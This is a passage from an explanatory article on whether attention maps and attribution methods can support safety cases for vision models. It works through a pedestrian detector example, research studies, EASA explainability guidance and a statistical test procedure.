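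The theorem doesn't cover every attribution method. A plain gradient correctly identifies sensitivity to a small enough change, though an engineer may not know in advance how small that is. Rollout isn't covered because its scores add up to one whatever the output is, but that isn't a point in its favor. Relevance propagation does divide up the output, so it would have the same difficulty as SHAP in the umbrella example.

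A later paper, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features that always occur together can be faithful, stable and complete. "Complete" here means instead that the ranking puts every pair of features in order. Suppose every crossing in the training data has both stripes and a beacon. One training run may produce a detector that relies on the stripes, and the next may produce one that relies on the beacon. A ranking faithful to both detectors has to change between them, so it isn't stable. This matters less for a safety claim about a particular detector, but it is another reason not to reuse an explanation after retraining.

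Sarpong and Commey cite a study of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and propose that researchers report theirs, including what counts as absence and what the baseline is. A reviewer could then tell whether two maps give conflicting accounts of the detector or measure different things.

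Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. To learn whether the detector depends on the stripes in a particular image, engineers could fade the stripes out in 20 steps and record the output each time. They would then have their answer for that image without using attribution. Attribution is more useful earlier, when the engineers have 1,410 patches to look through and nobody has yet thought to test the stripes.

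## What can attention evidence contribute to a safety case?

Suppose the pedestrian detector finds a person on a crossing, and the attention map is brightest on the stripes. What this map is worth in a safety case depends on the claim that engineers want to support with it:

| Claim | What attention contributes | What else the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| "This case deserves review" | Enough on its own, if flagged cases contain more failures than others | A check, done once, that they do |
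| "The model may rely on a false cue" | A reason to suspect a particular cue | Ablation, to find out whether the suspicion is right |
| "The model used the pedestrian" | A guess about which patches to test | Ablation of the person, with a comparison |
| "The model fails less than once in a million encounters" | Nothing | About three million independent encounters without a failure |

Engineers with time to review only 500 of 10,000 recorded encounters can choose them using any score that picks out failures better than chance, even if nobody knows why it works. Many already use attention this way. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) reports that attention remains a common tool for debugging transformers despite doubts about whether it shows causes.

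High attention weights on the crossing are also a fair reason to suspect that the model relies on the stripes, although the crossing may turn out to be an attention sink. The model may still rely on the stripes when those weights are low.

The claim that the model used the pedestrian is causal. To support it, engineers have to remove the pedestrian from the image, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the detection disappears. Even if it does, the model may have needed the crossing as well as the pedestrian.

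### Why heat maps give no failure rate

A heat map doesn't show how often each kind of encounter occurs or how often the detector misses someone in it. Even if engineers had a perfectly faithful map for each of three million encounters, they would know only which patches determined each output. To find the wrong outputs, someone would have to compare the outputs with where the people really were, and the engineers could then count the misses without the maps.

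Attention maps can't reduce the testing by much either. Suppose an attention score flags 15 percent of encounters, and engineers somehow establish that the detector never misses anyone in those. To claim fewer than one miss per million encounters overall, the zero-failure rule still requires 2.55 million unflagged encounters without a miss, which is 85 percent of the original 3 million.

### A robot whose attention predicts failure

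The most encouraging evidence for flagging cases comes from robotics. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot arm. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched one such model, π0.5, for attention heads that attend to the object the arm is about to approach. They ran the model once on each of four simulated tasks and scored every head by how much attention it gave first to the object to pick up and then to the place to put it. Head 3 in layer 12 scored highest, and they used it in their main experiments.

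They then recorded this head's attention in 80 episodes of longer tasks, 44 of which succeeded and 36 of which failed. The table shows how well different measures separated the two groups:

| Measure | AUC |
|---|---|
| Attention on the target, early in the episode | 0.93 |
| The same, divided by the target's area in the image | 0.89 |
| Attention on the target, whole episode | 0.78 |
| How spread out the attention was | 0.76 |
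| Attention on the target divided by its area, whole episode | 0.70 |
| Attention on the destination divided by its area, early | 0.55 |

"Early" means before the robot picked up the first object or in the first third of the episode, whichever ended sooner. A warning at that point leaves time to stop the arm. The last row is close to chance, so the head's attention to objects was informative only for the object that mattered at that moment.

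Picking the best of many heads can produce an impressive result by luck. This is less likely here because Park and colleagues chose the head for locating objects, not for predicting success, and used different tasks to choose it. But they chose it from only four episodes, and 0.93 is the best of several measures they tried on the same 80 episodes, so new episodes would probably give a lower figure. If the episodes are independent, a standard approximation gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.87 to 0.99. The episodes also come from a single group of tasks, and if some of those tasks are harder and also draw less attention to the target, the measure partly separates hard tasks from easy ones.

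Even a true AUC of 0.93 would fall far short of guaranteeing safety. A score with that AUC might catch 85 percent of failures while wrongly flagging 15 percent of successes. Almost half the episodes in the robot study failed. If the pedestrian detector instead misses only 100 people in 100,000 encounters, the same score would flag about 15,000 encounters, 85 of them real misses, and leave 15 misses unflagged. Engineers would have 85 percent fewer encounters to review, which is useful, but a car could not brake every time the score flagged one.

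The robot also has the advantage that its instruction names the target, while the pedestrian detector receives no such instruction. In the car, radar might indicate the target instead. Engineers could flag encounters in which the radar detects an object ahead but the detector's attention is mostly elsewhere, then test whether the detector misses pedestrians more often in those encounters.

Park and colleagues also used the attention head in a safety filter, which treats every object except the current target as an obstacle. When obstacles moved, the robot hit something in 14 to 34 percent of episodes, depending on the group of tasks, compared with 50 to 90.5 percent with a filter that fixed the obstacle's position at the start. The new filter also tracks every object at each step, so this comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from attention. If two objects have similar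 attention scores, the filter treats both as obstacles, which is a sensible default. But if the wrong object scores clearly higher, the filter takes it for the target and stops treating it as an obstacle.

### Attention on the right place and a wrong answer

An attention map that highlights the relevant part of an input is poor evidence that the output is correct. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, from the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families. They used images in which people had marked the region containing the answer, and compared the attention inside and outside that region, separately for right and wrong answers. The deeper layers gave the marked region much more attention than the rest of the image, even when the answer was wrong.

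One model attended to the right part of the picture but still wrongly connected the brand name Logitech with the words "nano receiver". Liu and colleagues suggest that the two terms often occur together in the training text and that this association overrode the image. They also suggest that models fail to use everything in a long input. They base both explanations on earlier research and do not test them in these experiments.

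They then used about 100 marked examples to select the 10% of layers whose attention best matched the marked regions. Highlighting whatever those layers attended to and giving the model the altered image consistently improved accuracy. This is good evidence that the selected layers find useful regions, but weaker evidence that the models had already recognised what was there, because a model can attend to a label and still misread it.

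The paper's method of cleaning the attention maps would be risky in a safety review. It treats any patch more than ten times brighter than every neighbour as noise and replaces it with the neighbours' average. This removes stray bright spots, some of which may be attention sinks, but it would also hide a misleading cue that is only one patch wide, such as a small metal token on an X-ray.

A more direct way to find out whether a model has recognised a hazard is to ask it. In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) made 60 pairs of images that differ only in one small region, typically less than 3 percent of the picture. In one pair, a traffic light turns red, and in another, the item on a child's saucer becomes a detergent pod. They asked three models whether a request, such as "Can I cross now?", was safe given the image, and separately a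 factual question, such as whether the light was red. Another 57 pairs kept the image the same and changed one word of the request.

The three models called unsafe images safe 78 times in total. In 61 of these cases, the model answered the factual question about the image correctly. In 54 of the 78, it also answered correctly for the safe version of the image, which a model that said yes to everything could not do.

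Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues looked for where information about the hazard was lost by copying the model's internal vectors from the safe image's run into the unsafe image's run, one layer and one group of positions at a time, and measuring how far the answer moved toward "safe". They also blocked attention between chosen positions. In early layers, the information that decided the answer was at the changed region of the image. In middle layers it was at the words after the image, and in later layers it was at the final position, where the model produces its answer. When a model recognised a hazard but still called the request safe, the information had not passed properly from the image to the words.

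Strengthening the attention from those words to selected image patches corrected 32 of 59 missed hazards, while none of four alternative methods corrected more than 18. The selected patches were the ones that pushed the words' vectors most strongly toward "unsafe". This may explain why the method worked when Dangal and Shakya's method, which increased attention to every function word, did not. Before using such a fix, engineers would also need to know how many safe images it causes the model to flag as unsafe.

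These experiments are causal because the researchers changed the attention and the vectors and measured the result. An ordinary attention map of the red traffic light would not have shown where the information was lost. The result also depends on the kind of change. When the researchers added random noise to the unsafe images instead of using the matched safe ones, the answer switched to "safe" in only 28 of the 66 pairs that the models had judged correctly.

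### Removing patches to find false cues

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, look for false cues by deleting one patch at a time. Their models divide an image into 196 patches, and a transformer can process the remaining 195 without anything in the gap, which avoids the problem of the grey rectangle. They record how much each deletion lowers the model's confidence in the right class, and then calculate

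index = largest drop from a patch outside the object's box / largest drop from a patch inside it

If deleting a patch of the crossing lowers the detector's confidence by 0.12, and no patch of the person lowers it by more than 0.08, the index is 1.5. Any value above 1 means the most influential patch is outside the box.

On ImageNet, the method found images where a watermark influenced the model more than the object did. On mammograms, it found cases where the influential patches were in fatty tissue outside the breast. The index was higher on average for images that at least one of the three models misclassified.

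Deleting patches takes 197 runs per image, so Kang and colleagues tested whether attention maps, which take one run, could replace it. They calculated the index, and a version based on averages, from both sources and correlated the results:

| How the model learned | Mean index, images all models classified correctly | Correlation between attention and deletion |
|---|---|---|
| From labels | 0.64 | 0.17 to 0.31 |
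| DINO, which learns without labels | 0.35 | 0.59 to 0.83 |
| MAE, which learns to fill in missing parts of images | 0.68 | 0.29 to 0.58 |

Attention was a reasonable substitute for deletion only in DINO. All three models have the same architecture, so engineers cannot tell from the architecture whether a model's attention maps will be informative. Kang and colleagues conclude that attention maps are best treated as qualitative pictures. A pedestrian detector that learns from labelled boxes may be most similar to the model in the first row, which had the weakest correlation.

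Deletion is also limited because the index treats everything outside the box as suspect, even though context is sometimes legitimate. Ping-pong balls had an average index between 3.2 and 4.8, probably because the ball often fills a single patch and the models recognised the scene around it. Kang and colleagues had no images with confirmed false cues to test against. They compared the index with a method that adds noise inside or outside the object, and for 60 to 80 percent of images the two agreed on whether the model relied more on the surroundings.

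Redundancy is a problem here too. A crossing may cover 50 patches, so engineers who suspect it should remove all of it at once.

### Do heat maps help people judge a model?

Engineers and reviewers have to interpret any map in a safety case, so it matters whether maps help them. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) randomly assigned 180 people with no background in computer vision to nine groups. All the groups saw a classifier's predictions for photographs of birds, and eight also saw explanations, with a different kind for each group.

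The participants then predicted whether the classifier would get each image right. This is a better test than asking whether they trusted the classifier, because participants do better if they distrust it when it is about to make a mistake. The five groups with heat maps did not do significantly better than the group with no explanations. Groups that saw which concepts mattered, or what change to the image would have changed the answer, did significantly better than the heat map groups. On a scale from 0 to 9, participants rated the usefulness of the heat maps between 1.5 and 2.1, and the other explanations between 6.1 and 7.4.

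None of these maps showed a transformer's attention weights, so the study is evidence about heat maps in general. The classifier was VGG-16, a convolutional network without attention layers, and Akula and Zhu use the "attention" in their title to mean any method that highlights important regions, including LIME and relevance propagation. With about 20 people in each group, the study could also have missed a modest benefit.

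The task also differs from a safety review because Akula and Zhu's participants had to forecast individual successes and mistakes. That is much harder to do from a heat map that highlights a wing than noticing a suspicious cue, which is all the students who saw explanations of the husky classifier had to do. Heat maps may help people think of a cue to test without helping them decide when to rely on the model.

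### What EASA asks of an explanation

EASA's concept paper sets out learning assurance and 19 objectives on explainability. It defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an application produces its results, in suitable detail and at a suitable time.

Explanations for developers, authorities and accident investigators should at least strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help detect remaining bias, and help show that the model has no unintended behaviour. The company chooses and documents its methods. EASA mentions saliency maps as one example for image models.

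An explanation for pilots and other users has to be clear and unambiguous, and relevant enough for them to assess whether a decision is appropriate. The level of detail should suit the user and the situation, since users can't read a long explanation in an emergency. EASA repeats in its 2026 paper for aviation authorities that the level of explanation should fit the safety and operational context.

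None of these objectives explicitly requires faithfulness. The closest is Objective EXP-17, a single sentence that requires the company to ensure the "validity" of each explanation. EASA suggests ways to meet most of the neighbouring objectives, but not this one. It makes sense to read "validity" as requiring faithfulness, because a pilot can't use an unfaithful explanation to assess a decision. But a company could meet the more detailed criteria, such as clarity and timing, with a map that is plausible but not faithful.

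EASA lists the weight that the system gave to each factor in its decision among the things a relevant explanation might contain. People can easily mistake an attention map for a measure of that weight.

EASA does not let companies use explanations to make up for poor performance. It treats learning assurance as a prerequisite for explainability, which it calls "impractical" without confidence in the model's performance. EASA (2026) has since proposed a third issue of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to advanced automation, including operations with no human user present. The consultation closed on 12 August 2026.

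### A procedure for the pedestrian detector

EASA's guidance does not apply to cars, but a carmaker that wants to use attention in its safety case still has to show that its explanations are valid. It could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the attention score on one set of drives. For example, engineers could find the heads that best locate people in labelled images, and measure what share of their attention falls on each person.
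2. On drives from other days, flag the 200 encounters with the lowest scores and draw another 200 at random from the rest. If the detector does not miss more people in the flagged group, abandon the score.
3. Look through the flagged encounters for a suspect, such as the stripes of a crossing. Add suspects from the hazard analysis, whether or not they are bright on the maps.
4. Draw a new random sample of encounters with people on crossings, regardless of their attention scores. Make one copy of each image with the stripes repainted as plain road, and another with an equal area of road repainted elsewhere.
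5. Run the detector on both copies and compare the losses.
6. Record the difference with its uncertainty, along with the version of the detector, the way the engineers edited the images and the rule they used to draw the sample.

The new sample in step 4 matters because the engineers picked the flagged encounters for their low attention on the person, so the stripes may have an unusually large effect in those encounters.

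Suppose the new sample contains 400 different people, one image each, and the detector finds all of them in the original images. The results for the edited copies are:

| | Found with other road repainted | Lost with other road repainted |
|---|---|---|
| Found with stripes repainted | 342 | 6 |
| Lost with stripes repainted | 46 | 6 |

The detector loses 52 people without the stripes and 12 in the comparison, so the stripes account for a difference of 40 in 400, or 10 percentage points. Only the people lost in one copy and found in the other affect the difference. If b is 46, c is 6 and n is 400, the 95 percent margin of error is approximately

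1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

which is 3.4 points. The safety case can then state that, for this version of the detector and this way of removing the stripes, their removal costs between 6.6 and 13.4 percentage points of the detections of people on crossings.

This shows that the detector relies on the stripes, but not how often it misses people who cross where there are none. Those people may also walk faster or step out from between parked cars. To estimate the miss rate, engineers need a random sample of encounters with these people.

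If the detector had lost nobody when the stripes were removed, the zero-failure rule would put the true loss rate below 3/400, or 0.75 percent. That would largely rule out dependence on the stripes, but not on any other cue. In this example it did lose some people, so the engineers would probably retrain it with more examples of people crossing plain road, then repeat the test on a fresh sample.
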